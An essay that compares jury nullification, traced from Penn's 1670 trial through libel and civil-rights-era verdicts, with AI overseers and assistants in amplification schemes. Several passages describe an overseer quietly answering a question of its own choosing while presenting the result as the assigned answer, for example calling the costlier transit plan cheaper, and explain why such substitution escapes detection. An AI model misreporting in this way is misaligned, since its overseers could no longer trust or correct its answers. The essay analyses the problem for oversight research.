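# Jury nullification as a precedent for AI overseers who answer a different question from the one assigned

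## Juries, amplification and the question each is given

Jurors in a criminal trial answer one narrow question about one defendant, using only the evidence the court admits. Sometimes they think a different question matters more, such as whether the law is fair or whether the defendant should have been prosecuted. Jury nullification is a jury's deliberate refusal, for reasons of conscience, to apply the law as instructed to the facts it finds. It usually takes the form of an acquittal. In England, the power to acquit according to conscience is usually called jury equity.

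Some proposals for supervising advanced AI put people and AI models in a position similar to a juror's. Under a method called amplification, a person who has to judge something too large to assess alone splits it into smaller questions and gives them to AI assistants. A person or model working on one of these questions might decide that it matters less than something nobody asked about. Courts have dealt with jurors in that position for centuries, and their rules explain both why jurors can answer the question they prefer and why it is so hard to tell when they have.

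### How a criminal trial divides the work

The question a jury receives can be very narrow. On 1 September 2021 five women broke windows and panels at JP Morgan Chase Bank in the name of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. CCTV cameras filmed them, they admitted it, and repairs were estimated at over £200,000. The Court of Appeal's *Rosemary Webster & Ors v The King* (2026) sets out what the trial judge asked the jury to decide. English law excuses people who damage property if they honestly believe that those entitled to consent would have done so had they known of the damage and its circumstances. For each defendant, the judge therefore asked whether the jurors were sure that she had not thought about who could consent and, if not, whether they were sure that she did not honestly believe those people would have agreed. A yes to either question meant a guilty verdict. The judge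 told the jurors that the seriousness of climate change, which was the defendants' reason for breaking the windows, was irrelevant. The jury convicted all five.

The judge in that trial also described how judges and jurors ordinarily divide the work. The judge decides what the law is, and jurors must accept it, though a higher court can correct the judge's legal errors. The jurors alone decide which witnesses to believe and what happened. They then apply the law to those facts, having sworn to give "a true verdict according to the evidence".

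The kind of verdict determines how much of its reasoning a jury must reveal. A general verdict is "guilty" or "not guilty", which combines facts and law, with no reasons given. In a special verdict, the jury answers stated factual questions and the judge draws the legal result. The two questions in the JP Morgan trial were a guide, which English courts call a route to verdict, rather than a special verdict. The jurors worked through them in private and announced only the outcome. A juror could have answered yes to the first question and still voted to acquit without anyone outside the room knowing.

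American courts often put special questions to civil juries but avoid them in criminal trials. Costa, a federal appeals judge, traced the aversion to the common law from before the country's founding, which held that such questions intruded on the jury's prerogative to vote on guilt without explaining itself. In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Francis P. Desmond, Appellant* (1982), the Third Circuit confirmed that there is no outright ban and added that some of the hostility to special verdicts stems from nullification.

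That hostility comes from a worry that special questions could "catechize" a reluctant juror out of an acquittal and into a conviction that merely seems more logical. A juror who answers each small question against the defendant can reach a verdict he would have resisted if asked for it directly. The First Circuit raised this worry in *United States v. Spock* in 1969 and restated it in *Heald v. S Mullaney*. According to the citation index Syfert, the Ninth Circuit relied on the same argument in a 2025 case, *United States v. Robert Manning*, though it acknowledged in a footnote doubts about whether general verdicts help defendants.

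On the other hand, a list of questions might help confused jurors, though the evidence for this is thin. *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"*, an article on special verdicts in criminal trials, reports research in which jurors with special verdicts understood the burden of proof better than a control group but were no better at applying it to a set of facts.

### Why a jury can acquit against the law

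The power of juries to nullify is a by-product of several rules that have other purposes. In an imaginary case, the jurors are sure that the defendant did what the prosecution alleges and understand that the law offers no defence, but they still vote to acquit.

When a jury acquits, the court hears only the verdict of "not guilty". *United States v. Ogull*, a 1957 federal case, records the argument that a jury's powers include reaching a general verdict without giving reasons or reporting its deliberations. The judge may suspect nullification but has no account of the jury's reasoning to examine.

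The judge also cannot punish jurors for their verdict. English law has recognised this protection since Bushell's Case in 1670, but it does not cover everything a juror does. In 2013 an English court found a juror named Davey in contempt for posting on Facebook, after his first day of a trial, that he had always wanted to hurt a paedophile and now could do it within the law. Parliament later created an offence for jurors whose conduct shows that they intend to decide on something other than the evidence, though the Court of Appeal held that the offence cannot cover delivering the verdict itself. Verdict's *A Fresh Look at Jury Nullification* describes a rare American example, Laura Kriho, who told her fellow jurors in a drugs case that they could acquit because the sentence was too harsh. One of them sent the judge a note, and Kriho was charged with contempt. Jurors in both countries therefore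 run a risk by talking that they can avoid by staying silent, which is one reason to expect nullification to leave few records.

English judges sometimes ordered juries to convict until 2005, when the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in *R v Wang* that no circumstances justify it. In *Caley-Knowles, R v* (Tuckey, 2006), the appeal court applied that ruling to two old convictions. One man had punched a former workmate on a train in 1972 and admitted it in court. The other had damaged the roof of Llandovery Town Hall in 1994 as a protest. In each case, the judge had told the jurors to return a guilty verdict and had not let them retire to consider it. The appeal court quashed both convictions, even though it accepted that neither man had any defence in law.

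Tuckey compared these with the case of Kelleher, who had knocked the head off a statue of Margaret Thatcher. Kelleher's judge had also told the jury that only one verdict was possible, but the jurors retired before returning it, and the conviction stood. So the fault that mattered in the two older trials was that the judge rather than the jury had decided the verdict. Judges in England may still give a blunt opinion of the evidence, as long as they leave the verdict to the jury.

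An acquittal is normally final. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024) shows most clearly how far this rule extends. Damian McElrath, a young man with serious mental illness, had killed his mother. A jury found him not guilty of malice murder by reason of insanity, but guilty but mentally ill of felony murder and aggravated assault for the same killing. Georgia's courts reasoned that the verdicts required contradictory findings about his state of mind, threw them out and authorised a new trial. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Georgia could not try him again for malice murder, because courts may not speculate about why a jury acquitted, even when its verdicts seem to contradict each other.

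Countries differ on whether an acquittal can be appealed. Canadian prosecutors can appeal if the judge made an error of law, but not on the ground that the jury was unreasonable. Verdicts in American civil trials are less protected still, because a judge can override one that no reasonable jury could have reached. A civil jury can also ignore its instructions, but its verdict is much less likely to survive.

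A criminal jury might instead convict against the law, perhaps because it finds the defendant repellent. Judges can prevent or overturn such a conviction. An English judge who finds the evidence too weak can direct an acquittal, and the Court of Appeal doubted that jurors have any power to refuse. An American judge can enter an acquittal after a guilty verdict. On appeal, English judges must quash any conviction they think unsafe, even if they don't doubt that the defendant did it, as the Llandovery case shows. The columnist in Verdict gives the usual reason for treating these convictions differently from acquittals against the law, which is that doing so keeps possibly biased officials from convicting someone whom a jury has cleared.

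This protection can miss convictions based on prejudice, though. Judges reviewing a conviction look at the evidence and at how the trial ran. If the evidence was strong enough for an honest jury to convict, jurors who convicted out of prejudice return the same one-word verdict, and the judges may find no sign of the prejudice.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the freedom to acquit should be called a right and whether anyone may tell jurors about it. In *HM Solicitor General v Trudi Ann Warner*, Saini (2024) thought the choice between "power" and "right" unhelpful and called jury equity a principle of law. Two years later, the Court of Appeal agreed that the freedom exists but found it incompatible with the juror's oath.

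### How amplification works

Training an AI system requires somebody who can tell how well it is doing. For some tasks nobody can, at least not in time. The results of an economic policy take years to arrive, and no single person can follow everything that happens on a large computer network. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed amplification, which would build the missing judgement from answers to smaller, manageable questions. The overseer here is the person or model whose answers or ratings train or check the system.

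Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit. A person receives the question "which design is better?" and splits it into questions about which would be more useful to passengers, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of an AI assistant answer these separately, and a copy working on cost might split its own question again, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person reads the answers and decides which design is better. In the next step, called distillation, a faster model trains on the original question and the final answer, so that it learns to produce directly the kind of answer the person reached with help. That model becomes the assistant in the next round, which lets the person manage slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

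*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version of amplification using a model, M, and a procedure, Amp(M), in which a human answers a question with access to M. Training consists of repeatedly making M imitate Amp(M). The human gets better help as M improves, so the target M imitates keeps changing. The finished model need not follow the steps that produced its training data. Christiano and colleagues expected it to stop splitting questions into parts and to return an answer without the working, much as a jury does.

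For this to succeed, the overseer has to choose smaller questions that bear on the large one and combine the answers with the large question in mind. The assistants have to answer the questions they receive. The scheme can tolerate inefficiency, since the smaller answers only need to help a little for the combined result to beat what one copy could do alone. It tolerates a change of purpose much less, because there is no outside answer key. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies", and that combining answers usually takes judgements of value as well as of fact. An overseer who quietly gives weight to something else therefore changes what the system learns to do.

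The assistants resemble jurors returning a special verdict, because they settle the parts and someone else draws the conclusion. The person at the top is closer to a jury returning a general verdict, because the last step mixes fact with value and only the result is passed on for distillation. The First Circuit's concern about step-by-step questions applies to the assistants, because someone who answers only the parts may help build a conclusion they would have resisted if asked about it as a whole.

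Christiano and colleagues thought coordinating AI assistants would be easier than coordinating people because all the copies train exclusively to solve the problem in front of them, so nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. When that assumption fails among people, nullification can result. Their experiments could not test the assumption, because a hand-coded program took the place of the human and had no views about whether a problem was worth solving. On five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, the system learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether humans can split up real tasks.

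### Four explanations for an unexpected answer

The assigned question is the one a juror or overseer is told to answer, along with any limits on what they may consider. A surprising answer may mean that someone ignored the question, but it can also have other causes.

Deliberate substitution means knowingly answering another question in place of the assigned one. *Conscience Acquittals* (Weatherby and Hammad, 2026), a barristers' argument for jury equity, describes the 1985 trial of Clive Ponting. Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, had told a member of parliament that ministers had misled Parliament about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The judge told the jury that Ponting had no legal defence, but the jury acquitted him. Weatherby and Hammad conclude that the jurors must have thought he had done a public service. This is an inference, because the jury gave no reasons,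 but it is hard to think of a likelier explanation. Similarly, suppose an overseer is asked only which of two transit designs costs less. She sees that the cheaper one abandons the poorest districts, so she reports that the other is cheaper.

People also answer the wrong question without noticing, often an easier one, which is called unintended substitution. The columnist in Verdict once sat on a New York grand jury, the body that decides whether a case should go to trial, and recalls a man with a sweet and disarming manner. As he was about to testify, one of the grand jurors encouraged him to fix his shirt, as though he were her son. The grand jury declined to charge him, and the columnist was sure the man's personality had played a part. If so, some of the jurors probably believed they had weighed the evidence when they had actually decided whether they liked him. An overseer asked to compare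 the risks of two transit plans could just as easily prefer the better-written one. Asking people who do this which question they answered would not help much, because they would sincerely name the assigned one.

A juror who misunderstands the instructions is a different case, because they are trying to answer the assigned question but are mistaken about what it is. In the JP Morgan trial, one juror sent the judge a note asking whether the defendants had to believe that the bank's people would consent before the damage, as when someone breaks a car window to free a trapped child, or only that they would come to consent afterwards, as a result of the damage. Several defendants had said that the shock would wake the shareholders up, so a juror who guessed the second reading could have acquitted in good faith. The judge settled the question by replying that the belief had to concern consent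 at the time of the damage.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's wider plan that he endorsed as reasonable, describes a similar error among AI assistants. The operator wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of assistants proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which does not understand what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times. The plan's intended remedy for such errors is to train assistants to check with the overseer whenever they are unsure what the overseer would approve of, much as a jury can send a note to the judge.

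Finally, the person may have understood the question and answered it, but read the evidence differently from everyone else. Wang, the defendant in the 2005 case, had carried a martial arts sword and a Gurkha-style knife in public. He said that he was a Buddhist who practised a traditional martial art, and that he had not wanted to leave the weapons at home unattended. The House of Lords thought that a jury would very likely have convicted him, but that his intentions were for jurors to weigh. Jurors who believed him and acquitted would have been doing their job. Similarly, two overseers who forecast passenger numbers from the same records can disagree about how long a trend will last and still both be doing their job.

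A jury that honestly disagrees about the facts and a jury that deliberately answers a different question can both return "not guilty". The Court of Appeal deals with this by calling an acquittal "perverse" only if the facts were undisputed and the law applied to them must lead to a conviction. An acquittal that might have depended on a disputed fact does not qualify, however far-fetched the jury's view may seem. Ponting's acquittal was perverse by this standard, but an acquittal in the JP Morgan trial would not have been, because the jurors might have believed what the defendants said about the shareholders. The test is a sound way to avoid falsely accusing juries of nullification, but it misses every case of nullification in which the facts were open to argument.

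A person who objects to the assigned question can also refuse openly, by saying that they will not answer it, instead of answering a different question and presenting the result as an answer to the assigned one. The overseer with doubts about the cheap transit design could send the question back and explain that she will not rank the plans on cost alone. A juror can tell the others that he will not apply the law. If he holds out, the jury may hang, meaning it cannot reach the agreement required for a verdict, and to outsiders this looks the same as a disagreement about the facts.

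## Trial records from 1670 to the civil rights era

Historians have to infer nullification in old trials from verdicts that are hard to explain any other way. The most famous, returned by a London jury in 1670, led to the rule that English judges cannot punish jurors for their verdicts, though it is not certain that those jurors meant to defy the law.

### The trial of Penn and Mead

On 14 August 1670 William Penn, the Quaker who later founded Pennsylvania, preached outdoors to a large crowd in Gracechurch Street because the city authorities had locked the Quakers' usual meeting places. Constables arrested Penn and another Quaker, William Mead. The Conventicles Act already punished worship outside the Church of England. Prosecutors instead charged the two men under the common law with causing an unlawful assembly and disturbing the peace (Green, 1985, *Verdict According to Conscience*).

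Three witnesses said the crowd was so noisy that they could not hear Penn. Penn and Mead proudly admitted that they had met to preach and pray. When Penn asked which law he had broken, the Recorder, a senior city judge, said it was the common law and refused to run through so many years of cases, saying he could not. Penn answered that if the law was common, "it should not be so hard to produce". Mead told the jurors that a riot was three or more people meeting to beat a man or force their way onto someone's land. The judges sent both men to an enclosure away from the bench. The Recorder then told the jury that the charge was preaching and drawing a tumultuous crowd.

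Eight jurors were ready to convict and four, including Edward Bushell, were not. The judges berated the four and sent the jury back. The jurors returned to say that Penn was guilty of speaking in Gracechurch Street. The Recorder told them they "had as good say nothing", and the Lord Mayor asked whether they meant that Penn had spoken to an unlawful assembly. Some jurors answered that they "allowed of no such word", according to an early printed account reproduced by Linguistic DNA, a research project on early English texts. All twelve then signed a verdict finding Penn guilty of "Speaking or Preaching to an Assembly" and Mead not guilty.

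The judges rejected this too. FIJA, an American group that campaigns for nullification, quotes the Recorder's threat to lock the jurors up "without Meat, Drink, Fire, and Tobacco" until they gave a verdict the court would accept. The jurors spent the following nights under guard, though the evidence that they starved throughout is weaker than later retellings suggest. They then dropped the partial verdict and found both men not guilty. The court fined each juror forty marks, about £27, and ordered them to prison until they paid.

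The partial verdict is the most relevant part of the case for anyone who relies on other people's answers. The jurors had told the judges which part of the charge they accepted and which word they rejected. This was close to open refusal, and the judges could have learned from it exactly where the jurors disagreed with the charge. Because the judges insisted on "guilty" or "not guilty", they got an acquittal, from which they could learn much less.

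It is harder to say whether the acquittal was nullification. It was not perverse by the Court of Appeal's modern test, since the jurors might have doubted that there had been any real disturbance. Green thinks it more likely that they doubted the disturbance and also believed that the prosecution had to prove an unlawful purpose. If so, they disagreed with the judges about what the law was, which is different from understanding a law and refusing to apply it. They had heard Mead's definition and very little from the Recorder.

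Samuel Starling, the Lord Mayor who had presided at the trial, saw the jury's conduct as plain defiance. He replied to the Quakers' account in *An Answer to the Seditious and Scandalous Pamphlet*, signed "S. S." He accused the jury of giving two contrary verdicts and defended the fines as necessary to prevent a failure of justice.

### What Vaughan decided in Bushell's Case

Eight of the jurors paid their fines. Bushell and three others refused, and challenged their imprisonment in the Court of Common Pleas. Judges had been fining juries for some years. The House of Commons had resolved in 1667 that the practice was illegal, but its bill to ban it never became law. Chief Justice John Vaughan, who had served on the committee for that bill, ruled for Bushell. Lawyers usually date the decision to 1670, though Green puts Vaughan's opinion in late 1671.

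Vaughan argued mainly that a judge can hardly know whether jurors have broken their oath or gone against the law. Two people can hear the same testimony and honestly draw opposite conclusions, as barristers and judges often do. A juror who follows his own conclusion is keeping his oath, so a judge may fine him only for giving a verdict he does not believe. A judge also has difficulty showing that a jury has gone against the law, because his direction takes the form "if these are the facts, this is the law", and a general verdict does not reveal which facts the jury found. Vaughan added that jurors came from the neighbourhood of the crime and might know things about it that nobody had mentioned in court.

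If a judge asked the jurors for their view of the facts before they gave a verdict, Vaughan's early draft allowed him to set aside a verdict that contradicted their answers. In the final version, Vaughan wrote that jurors might honestly change their minds between answering and giving the verdict. Green calls this the weakest link in the argument. Some Quakers had admitted attending a meeting and offered no innocent account of it, so the juries that acquitted them had clearly rejected the judges' view of the law.

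Later advocates of nullification have often treated Vaughan as their founder. *Between Local Knowledge and National Politics*, by Stern, shows that Vaughan never defended a right to disregard the law. He did not write about jurors deciding by "conscience", a word that some of his contemporaries used as code for nullification. When he addressed the subject, he insisted that jurors take the law from the judge. In Stern's reading, Vaughan thought nullification was wrong but almost impossible to detect.

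Vaughan also saw that punishing jurors for surprising verdicts would defeat the purpose of having them. If they had to find as the judge directed or pay a fine, he wrote, the jury would be "but a troublesome delay". He therefore protected honest disagreement, which also protected defiance because nobody could reliably tell the two apart. The designers of an amplification scheme would face a similar problem if they corrected every answer they did not expect, because an overseer adds nothing if its answers always have to match someone else's.

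Stern traces how this argument about evidence became a claim of right. Vaughan's opinion was printed in 1677, and two years later the law requiring government approval of publications lapsed. Charles II's government began prosecuting its Whig opponents for seditious libel and treason, and London grand juries full of Whigs refused to indict several of them. Whig pamphleteers defended these refusals by citing Vaughan, especially on jurors' local knowledge. This argument was weak even for trial juries, since the courts had stopped drawing them from the immediate neighbourhood in the previous century. It was weaker still for grand juries, which did not have to come from the neighbourhood. The pamphleteers also relied on Vaughan's remark that a general verdict resolves law and fact together. By the end of the eighteenth century, lawyers had long read Bushell's Case as supporting a jury's right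 to decide the law.

The government could still look for other jurors. After a London grand jury refused to charge Stephen Colledge, a Whig accused of treason, prosecutors took the case to Oxford and won a conviction. The Quakers had complained of something similar in 1670. After Penn's jurors were imprisoned, a new jury convicted Penn's associate Thomas Rudyard and several others. According to the Quakers' account, the clerk had picked the new jurors "here and there" instead of calling them in order.

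### Seditious libel and the narrow question

The closest historical parallel to an overseer with a narrow assigned question comes from eighteenth-century trials for seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into disrepute, even if it was true. Judges asked jurors only whether the defendant had published the writing and whether its words meant what the prosecution alleged, for instance that a set of initials stood for a particular minister. The judges decided for themselves whether the writing was seditious and whether the defendant had a criminal intent.

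The form of the verdict made this limit hard to accept. The judge told jurors to say "guilty" if they answered yes to both of their questions. Green describes the result as a special verdict in the form of a general one. In an ordinary special verdict, the jury would have reported that the man had published the pamphlet, and the judge would have been responsible for calling it a crime. Here jurors had to pronounce someone guilty of sedition after being told that sedition was not for them to decide. An AI assistant asked only whether one plan costs less than another could be in a similar position if it knew that its answer would determine which plan went ahead.

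Judges had also tried to confine juries to questions of fact in murder cases. In Hood's Case in 1666, Chief Justice Kelyng told jurors to decide only whether Hood had killed the victim, because whether the killing was murder or manslaughter was a matter of law. He fined them forty shillings each when they did not follow his direction. Most judges, however, let juries in homicide cases decide whether there had been provocation and apply the law to what they found. Green points out that this let jurors disguise a rejection of the law as a finding of fact, which Kelyng wanted to stop.

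The judges' supporters had reasons for keeping the question of sedition away from juries. A judge could read the writing himself, and judges had no longer served at the king's pleasure since the constitutional settlement that followed the revolution of 1688. Juries in political cases might follow the passions of the day. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice who presided over many of the later trials, warned that if twelve jurors could decide for themselves what was seditious, "no counsel could advise, whether a paper was or was not punishable".

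Their opponents disagreed among themselves about what jurors were entitled to do. Some followed the lawyer John Hawles, whose 1680 tract treated jurors as judges of law as well as fact. Others accepted that the judge decided the law but said that intent and sedition were questions of fact, just as intent was in a murder trial. This difference affects how we should classify an acquittal. A juror who thought he could overrule the judge on the law was nullifying in the judge's view, while one who thought intent was a fact believed he was answering a question that was legally his to decide.

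### From Zenger to the Dean of St Asaph

The best-known of these trials was John Peter Zenger's, held in colonial New York in 1735. *The ties between the Lindsay Clancy mistrial* (Kennedy, 2026) describes Zenger as a German immigrant who printed the *New-York Weekly Journal* for enemies of the royal governor, William Cosby. His lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, admitted that Zenger had printed the paper and argued that what it said was true. According to Famous Trials, a law-school website, the court had told the jurors they could decide only whether Zenger had printed it. They acquitted him anyway. Since Hamilton had already conceded the printing, it is hard to see how they could have reached that verdict by answering the question they were given.

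Hamilton's defence drew on Hawles's tract, which a London publisher had reprinted three years earlier, and the report of the trial soon helped opponents of the libel law in England. In 1752 the government prosecuted a London bookseller, William Owen, for selling a pamphlet that criticised the House of Commons. His lawyer, the future Lord Camden, pointed out that the charge accused Owen of publishing "maliciously". He argued that the jury should acquit if nobody had proved the malice, just as a jury trying someone for assault with intent to kill would have to be sure of the intent. He did not ask the jury to overrule the judge. The jurors, who included grocers, drapers and a sugar-baker, acquitted Owen.

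In 1770 the government prosecuted three men over a letter by Junius, an anonymous critic of its policies. The same lawyer defended all three, largely repeating Camden's arguments, and Mansfield stated the same law at each trial. One jury convicted the bookseller John Almon. A second jury found the publisher Henry Woodfall "guilty of printing and publishing only", and the court ordered a new trial, which never took place. A third jury acquitted the publisher John Miller despite clear evidence that he had published the letter.

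Much as Penn's jurors had a century earlier, Woodfall's jurors answered the part of the question they accepted, and they used the word "only" to show that they had not agreed to the rest. Miller's jurors acquitted him outright, which is better evidence of nullification, though they may simply have believed the defence lawyer's account of the law.

Some jurors may have acquitted to avoid trouble with their neighbours or customers, as well as for reasons of conscience. London newspapers that supported the radical politician John Wilkes often printed jurors' names in these cases, and Green notes that no juror could expect to convict a publisher anonymously.

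The argument came to a head in the case of William Shipley, the Dean of St Asaph, who had published a dialogue on government by his brother-in-law, Sir William Jones. The government declined to prosecute him, but in 1783 Thomas Fitzmaurice brought a private prosecution, alleging that the dialogue incited rebellion. The jury found Shipley "guilty of publishing only", and the trial judge entered this as a conviction. Shipley's barrister, Thomas Erskine, asked for a new trial on the ground that the jury should have considered the whole charge. Mansfield's court refused in 1784 and upheld the practice of asking juries only the narrow question. It then threw out the conviction because the indictment had not properly tied the dialogue to the king and his government.

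Shipley's case is a real example of what worried the First Circuit about step-by-step questions. The jurors were willing to say that Shipley had published a pamphlet, and the judge turned that answer into a conviction for sedition. The charge turned out not to have described the offence properly, and nothing the jurors were asked to decide would have revealed that fault.

### What persuaded libel juries

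Individual trials cannot show what usually moved these jurors, but the historian Otis (2022) looked for a pattern in state libel trials from 1699 to 1792. Otis's *Jury Nullification Appendix*, which accompanies the article "Guilty of Publishing Only", collects the trials from printed law reports and judges' papers and compares the defendants' arguments with the verdicts. Defendants did better when they appealed to the truth of the statement, the author's intent or the freedom of the press than when they denied knowingly publishing anything or targeting anyone.

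The jury's assigned question was whether the printer had published the story, and the judge had ruled out considering whether it was true. Printers still had more success arguing that the story was true than denying that they had published it, which suggests that many of these jurors cared more about the story's truth than about their assigned question.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that lawyers choose their arguments to suit the case. A lawyer with a popular client and an unpopular minister to attack would naturally talk about freedom of the press, and might have won whatever he said. A lawyer with neither advantage might have had only a denial to offer. The verdicts are also better evidence about the tradesmen and merchants who sat on such juries than about the English-speaking public as a whole, though Otis concludes from them that the public took a broad view of press freedom.

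### Fox's Libel Act

Parliament changed the jury's question in 1792 with Fox's Libel Act, which let the jury give a general verdict "upon the whole matter put in issue". Erskine had a key role in its passage, according to Phillips in *Politics of Libel*. Under the Act, judges could no longer require a conviction merely because the defendant had published the writing and it meant what the prosecution alleged. They could still give their opinion on whether the writing was seditious, as they gave directions in other cases.

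The Act let jurors apply the law of sedition to the writing in front of them, as they already applied the law of murder to a killing. It did not tell them that they could ignore the law. Six members of the House of Lords predicted "confusion and destruction" in a signed protest. Sir Thomas Townshend had answered such fears in a debate more than twenty years earlier, when he said that anyone unfit to judge a libel was unfit to sit in a case of life and death.

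In the following years juries convicted more often in seditious libel cases. One possible explanation is that some earlier jurors had objected less to punishing sedition than to convicting someone of it without being allowed to consider whether the publication was seditious. Once jurors could consider that question, they often agreed with the government. But these were also years of war with revolutionary France, when many people feared radicals. Green thinks this fear affected verdicts, so the change in the jury's question may not explain the whole increase.

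Even so, the episode weakens the idea that disobedient jurors simply wanted to let people off. If that had been their only motive, a wider question should have given them more excuses to acquit. If an organisation's overseers keep adding "only" to their answers, it might do well to check whether the question leaves something out before replacing the overseers.

### Rescuers under the Fugitive Slave Act

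The American cases that advocates of nullification cite most proudly involve slavery. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which many Northerners hated, strengthened slaveholders' power to recover people who had escaped to the free states and made it a crime to help those people get away. In 1851 a crowd in Syracuse, New York, broke into a jail and freed a man held as a fugitive. Prosecutors indicted 24 people but dropped the remaining charges after the first four trials produced three acquittals and one conviction. Prosecutors in Boston also gave up on rescue cases after acquittals and hung juries.

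These verdicts are less ambiguous than Penn's. Nobody disputed that the rescue had happened, the law was clear, and the public was intensely hostile to that law. The remaining doubt is usually about the individual defendant. When a crowd breaks into a jail, a juror can honestly wonder whether a particular man did more than stand nearby. A juror who hated the Act might also have been quicker to doubt, without noticing why. In that case the juror would have answered a different question partly on purpose and partly without meaning to, and might not have been able to say how much of each was involved.

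Some acquittals listed as jury nullification probably were not. In September 1851, a slaveholder died in a fight at Christiana, Pennsylvania, while trying to seize people who had escaped from him. The government tried Castner Hanway, a white neighbour, for treason, and the jury quickly acquitted him. But the judge had told the jury that what happened at Christiana did not amount to treason, so even jurors who supported the Fugitive Slave Act could have acquitted Hanway by following the judge's instructions.

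The Syracuse figures also show that a few refusals can stop a prosecution. After three acquittals in four trials, the government had reason to expect more if it tried the other twenty cases. Juries had a similar effect during Prohibition, when many refused to convict people for breaking the alcohol laws.

### White juries in the South

The same power protected people who had murdered Black Americans. Famous Trials describes cases from the 1950s and 1960s in which Southern juries with no Black members let white supremacists go free for killing Black people or civil rights activists, despite overwhelming evidence of guilt. In September 1955, a jury of white men in Sumner, Mississippi, deliberated for a little over an hour before acquitting Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a fourteen-year-old Black boy from Chicago. A few months later the two men described the killing in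 a magazine interview, knowing that no court in Mississippi could try them again for the murder.

Till's case has the same difficulty as Penn's. The defence claimed that the body from the river might not have been Till's, so the jurors had a disputed fact to point to. Their verdict therefore does not count as perverse under the Court of Appeal's strict test, even though hardly anyone now thinks it was honest. The later confession proved that the defendants were guilty, but it could not prove what the jurors believed when they voted.

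Some defenders of nullification blame jury selection, because officials kept Black citizens off these juries. They add that the same white voters elected the sheriffs, prosecutors and judges, so most such killings never reached a jury, and prosecutors often pursued the rest half-heartedly. This account is largely right as history, but it does not remove the difficulty. A legal system that lets one jury follow its conscience cannot deny the same freedom to a jury with a worse one, so the Syracuse and Sumner jurors had the same protection.

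Congress had faced this problem much earlier, during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when it tried to secure the rights of freed slaves in the defeated states. *Reconstruction and the Transformation of Jury Nullification* (Bressler 2011) argues that the Republicans who controlled Congress came to see nullification as incompatible with the new constitutional rights they had to protect. White Southern jurors could make those rights worthless by refusing to convict people who violated them. Mormon jurors in the Utah Territory could undermine the law against polygamy in the same way.

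The Republicans responded by supporting legislation to keep likely nullifiers off juries in large numbers, even where this would exclude most of the local population. Some of this legislation would have excluded people who believed that a federal criminal law was unconstitutional, which was then a respectable opinion. Other historians have emphasised that these Congresses opened juries to Black citizens and concluded that they wanted to strengthen juries. Bressler thinks they also wanted to limit what juries could do.

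This legislation came less than twenty years after the Syracuse trials. The Republican party had grown out of opposition to slavery, and many of its supporters had admired the Northern juries that defied the Fugitive Slave Act, which returned people to slavery. They had since seen juries use the same power against laws meant to protect the people who had been freed, so their change of position was not simply hypocrisy.

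Bressler makes a legal argument as well as a historical one, offering a new constitutional justification for *Sparf*, the Supreme Court's 1895 ruling that jurors must take the law from the judge. Bressler concedes that no single account can settle what the Constitution originally meant. The article's evidence is mainly about what members of Congress wanted. Whatever their legislation achieved did not last, as the all-white juries of the 1950s show.

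When courts cannot examine a verdict, people who want to influence it tend to fight over who sits on the jury. This happened in the cases of Rudyard and Colledge, during Reconstruction, and again when Southern officials kept Black citizens off juries. Anyone who runs a system of AI overseers will have much more control over who or what judges than these officials had, and could remove overseers for refusing a bad question as easily as for refusing a good one.

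### Convictions against the law

Most of this history concerns acquittals. A trial in which jurors clearly convicted someone they thought the law should acquit is much harder to find, though judges and writers seem to have expected such verdicts. Stern, citing the legal historian John Langbein, lists royal pardons among the remedies that seventeenth-century judges could seek when a jury convicted against their direction. Green quotes a 1771 tract that praised English juries for their mercy and relied on the king's pardon to deal with any "vindictive" ones.

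The clearest examples on record come from judges who openly disagreed with a jury. In 1931 Alabama prosecuted nine Black teenagers, later known as the Scottsboro Boys, who were accused of raping two white women on a train. One of the women withdrew her accusation and testified for the defence at the 1933 retrial of Haywood Patterson, one of the nine. The jury convicted him and sentenced him to death. The judge, James Horton, set the verdict aside because the evidence did not support it. Horton lost his seat at the next election, and a later jury convicted Patterson again.

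Patterson's jurors may have believed the remaining accuser. Or they may have decided that acquitting a Black man over a white woman's word was unthinkable, whatever the evidence. In that case they would have answered a different question from the one assigned, but not necessarily consciously, since people with strong enough prejudices can mistake them for a judgment about who is telling the truth.

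A single juror can also block an acquittal. Kennedy describes the 2026 mistrial of Lindsay Clancy, where the issue was whether she was criminally responsible for strangling her three children. One juror held out against a verdict of not guilty, so the jury hung and Clancy was neither acquitted nor convicted. Kennedy thinks the juror ignored the prosecution's duty to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and calls this nullification in its less usual direction. But a juror may also hold out because the evidence has convinced him.

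Jurors have sometimes convicted because they were afraid. In the 1660s Kelyng tried a man who had killed a boy by beating him about the head with a broomstick for careless work. The jury wanted to return manslaughter but changed the verdict to murder after Kelyng threatened to fine them, and the man was hanged. Kelyng's view of the law was probably correct. The case shows that a verdict can match the instructions without being the jurors' own answer. Someone who read only the verdict would have thought the jury had simply followed its instructions.

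### What the trial records leave out

Most of the detail about Penn's trial comes from two accounts, one by the defendants and one by the Lord Mayor. They agree on much of what happened, but each side wrote to win an argument about the jury. Both accounts report what people said in open court, and none of the twelve jurors left an explanation of why they moved from the partial verdict to a full acquittal. They may have acted on principle, or they may have concluded that the court would let them go home only if they returned a verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty".

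The surviving cases are also a skewed sample, because reporters and pamphleteers wrote about trials that were politically important or had surprising results. They had little reason to write about an ordinary jury that disliked a law and convicted anyway. Otis's collection is broader than the usual few famous cases, but it still depends on which trials somebody thought worth reporting or keeping notes on. Convictions against the law are probably even less visible, since most were noticed only if a judge objected or someone with influence asked for a pardon.

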